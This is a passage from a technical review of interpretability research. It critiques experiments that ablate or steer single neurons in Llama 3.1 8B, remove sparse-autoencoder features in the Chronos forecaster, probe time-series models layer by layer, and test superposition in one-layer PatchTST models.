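Traylor and colleagues also trained 20 more models that differed only in their random starting weights. Five answered everything correctly, and in three of those five, both the key patch and the query patch soon worked every time. The other 15 scored between 94 and 99.99 per cent on the task, but in some of them patching worked as little as 49 per cent of the time. The patches were designed to change only one step's keys or one query, so they may have missed the same information spread over more positions. These models may also use another strategy. Good performance on the task therefore doesn't show that a model's queries detect the register.

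### Single neurons as causal units

Kong and colleagues changed thousands of gates at once, while Arora and colleagues measured how few neurons a language model needs to make a simple grammatical choice. They gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars" and compared its scores for "have" and "has".

The method first estimates how much each neuron contributes to the difference between the two scores. It then keeps the neurons with the largest estimates and sets all the others to their average activations. Faithfulness is the share of the original difference that remains when only the selected neurons work normally. Completeness is the share that remains when only the others do, so a low value is better. For example, if the original difference is 4 and averaging every neuron reduces it to 0, a difference of 3.8 with only the selected neurons working gives a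 faithfulness of 0.95, and a difference of 0.2 with only the others working gives a completeness of 0.05.

The second measure checks for backup neurons, because if others could do the same job, the difference would remain without the selected ones. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The sentences came from four simple templates, with 40 test pairs for each, so other kinds of text may require many more neurons.

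Each neuron in this study is the product of a gate value and an up value. The estimation method splits the credit for that product equally between the two factors, so it can identify an important neuron but can't show whether the gate or the up branch carries the feature.

A second experiment tested neurons with readable descriptions. For questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful labels. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying all the activations in a group by a chosen factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, the model named the capitals of other states when the "Texas" group was suppressed.

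Two of the 23 neurons are in the first layer. One has a label related to the word "state" and belongs to the only group that didn't change the answer. The other responds mainly to Houston and belongs to the "Dallas" group, which did change the answer. But that group also contains a neuron from a later layer, so the experiment can't isolate the first-layer neuron's effect.

The best evidence for a single neuron comes from neuron 8079 in layer 23. The researchers multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions, and for most questions they could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital. These factors are much less extreme than −4 or 4, so unnatural activations are less of a concern. Varying other strongly active neurons in the same way would show how specific the effect is. The result shows that one neuron can control a recognisable step in a model's reasoning,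 but this step comes long after the first layer.

### Removing features from Chronos

Researchers have run far fewer such tests on forecasting models, and most concern dictionary features instead of gates or queries. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) trained sparse autoencoders at six points in the largest original Chronos model, three in its encoder and three in its decoder. The ablations cover blocks 5, 11 and 23 (counting from 0) of the 24-block encoder, which reads the past values.

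To remove a feature, Mishra set its coefficient to 0, used the autoencoder to turn the remaining coefficients back into an activation vector, and put that vector into the model. Mishra measured error with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which suits forecasts that give probabilities for a range of values and is lower for better forecasts. The table shows how much the error rose when features were removed one at a time, and the error at the start and end of a run in which each removed feature stayed removed.

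| Encoder block | Features tested | Median rise, one removed | Largest rise, one removed | Error as removals accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 7.05 to 21.54 |
| 11 | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 2.61 to 25.32 |
| 23 | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 3.62 to 2.73 |
| 23, larger run | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 3.59 to 3.58 |

Each of the 392 single-feature removals increased the model's error. Mishra concludes that the model uses every tested feature and that the middle of the encoder matters most.

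The first conclusion probably goes too far. The autoencoder's reconstruction is never exact, so using it can harm the forecast even when no feature is removed. If the autoencoder alone raises the error by 2.3 and removing a feature adds only 0.05, the measured rise will be 2.35. The larger run at block 23 looks very much like this. Each of the 200 features raised the error by almost the same amount (a standard deviation of 0.03), but removing all 200 together made no difference. The necessary control is to compare each ablation with the autoencoder's output when every feature is present. Another option is to add the reconstruction error back to the activations.

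This problem can't explain the rise of 38.61 from removing one feature at block 11, which is about 30 times the median there. A few features in blocks 5 and 11 clearly have a large effect. But removing 64 features from block 11 raised the error by only about 23, less than removing that one feature. Since Mishra ranked the features in much the same way for both tests, the 64 probably include it. If so, the largest rise may partly reflect an unnatural combination of activations that becomes less harmful when other features are also removed. Replacing the feature's coefficient with its value from another series would be a gentler test.

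Mishra also labelled features by comparing their activity with known properties of synthetic series. The most common label in block 11 was an upward shift in level, given to 1,024 of the 8,192 features. Mishra suggests that detecting abrupt changes is central to the model's forecasts. However, block 23 has more features with this label (1,097), and removing features there did much less harm. The number of features with a label is therefore a poor guide to how much the model depends on that property.

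The description of block 5 as a layer for "low-level frequency features" has weaker support. Only 404 of its features were labeled. Of these, 97 responded to high frequencies and 10 to low ones, but 112 responded to upward or downward shifts in level. Block 5 is also the sixth block, so its features already depend on several rounds of attention.

### Which patterns are readable at which depth

*On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models* (Pandey, Neog and Jajoo, 2025) reports different results for the early layers of the same family of models. Pandey, Neog and Jajoo generated seven kinds of synthetic series and trained linear probes on every layer of Chronos and of MOMENT, another large time-series model. Each probe was trained to predict a parameter used to generate the series, such as the slope of a trend, the size of a shift or the frequency of a wave.

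Most of these numbers were about as readable in the second layer as in any later one. Trends, level shifts and the dependence of each value on the previous one were the easiest to read. Changes in variance became more readable in later layers. Frequencies and stretched or compressed waves were hard to read in every layer.

Mishra found some features for high frequencies in an early block, whereas Pandey and colleagues found frequency hard to read. Both results can be correct. An autoencoder feature is labelled "high frequency" if it tends to be more active on fast oscillations. A linear probe has to recover the frequency itself as a weighted sum of the entries in a single vector that summarises the whole series. As with volatility, a linear filter's response to a wave averages to about 0 over complete cycles, so a nonlinear step would have to measure the size of the response before averaging.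 First-layer units could therefore respond to oscillations without making the frequency readable to this kind of probe.

The early success with trends and level shifts is encouraging for reading first-layer units, but it doesn't show that those units detect these patterns. Some of these numbers are easy to calculate from the series itself, so a probe might recover them from a network with random weights. Pandey and colleagues also found that their probes became less accurate when a series combined two patterns, so a unit that seems selective on clean synthetic data may respond to the wrong pattern in a real series. Probe results also don't show which patterns the forecasts depend on.

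The patching results of Kalnāre and colleagues suggest that early attention matters in their speaker classifier. Replacing the output of the whole first attention layer raised the probability of the correct speaker by 0.89, and later layers had smaller effects. However, the large effect is partly to be expected, because a change to the first layer affects everything after it. The model also passes its input through three convolutional layers before the first attention layer, so that layer's queries aren't computed directly from the raw series. The researchers replaced the heads' outputs, not their queries, and analysed only two pairs of recordings.

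### A forecaster with only one layer

In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) trained one-layer versions of PatchTST on eight standard forecasting datasets. They were about as accurate as the published three-layer models on weather and electricity data, but clearly worse on some other datasets, with up to 16 per cent more squared error.

The feed-forward layer in these models has between 32 and 256 ungated GELU neurons, depending on the dataset. Yıldırım trained autoencoders with 0.5, 1 and 4 times as many dictionary entries as neurons, and replaced the real activations with their reconstructions. If the neurons stored many overlapping features, the largest dictionary should have preserved the forecasts much better than the smallest. On average, the difference in forecast error was only 0.214 per cent.

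The Electricity dataset is the most informative case because the model depends heavily on its feed-forward layer there. For forecasts 96 steps ahead, setting all the layer's neurons to 0 raised the error by 131 per cent. Replacing their activations with reconstructions from the half-size dictionary raised it by 3.3 per cent, and using the largest dictionary raised it by 2.9 per cent. On several other datasets, removing the whole layer raised the error by less than 5 per cent. Even a poor dictionary could do little harm on those datasets, so a small difference between dictionaries is weaker evidence about superposition.

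Yıldırım also multiplied the ten most active dictionary features by five. This changed the forecasts by an average of 0.031 in standardised units, which the paper describes as minimal. The largest change, on electricity data, was 0.061, which isn't negligible because it is nearly a quarter of the average forecast error of 0.262. Still, even this strong amplification had a limited effect, so no small set of features seems to control the forecast.

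These results are promising for reading first-layer units in forecasting models, because a model that doesn't need superposition can give each feature its own neuron. But it could also spread each feature over several neurons, and Yıldırım didn't test individual neurons or examine attention. In their experiment on simulated volatility, Huang and Wang intervened just after the embedding, but on a direction found by a probe rather than on a gate or query.

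A one-layer forecaster with a gated MLP would allow a much more direct test. A researcher could hold one gate at its average value and check whether the error rises mainly in windows that contain a jump. The matched controls would be other gates that raise the total error by the same amount when held at their averages. To test a query, the researcher could replace it with the query from a patch that has no jump, leave the keys and values unchanged, and check whether both the attention and the forecast change.
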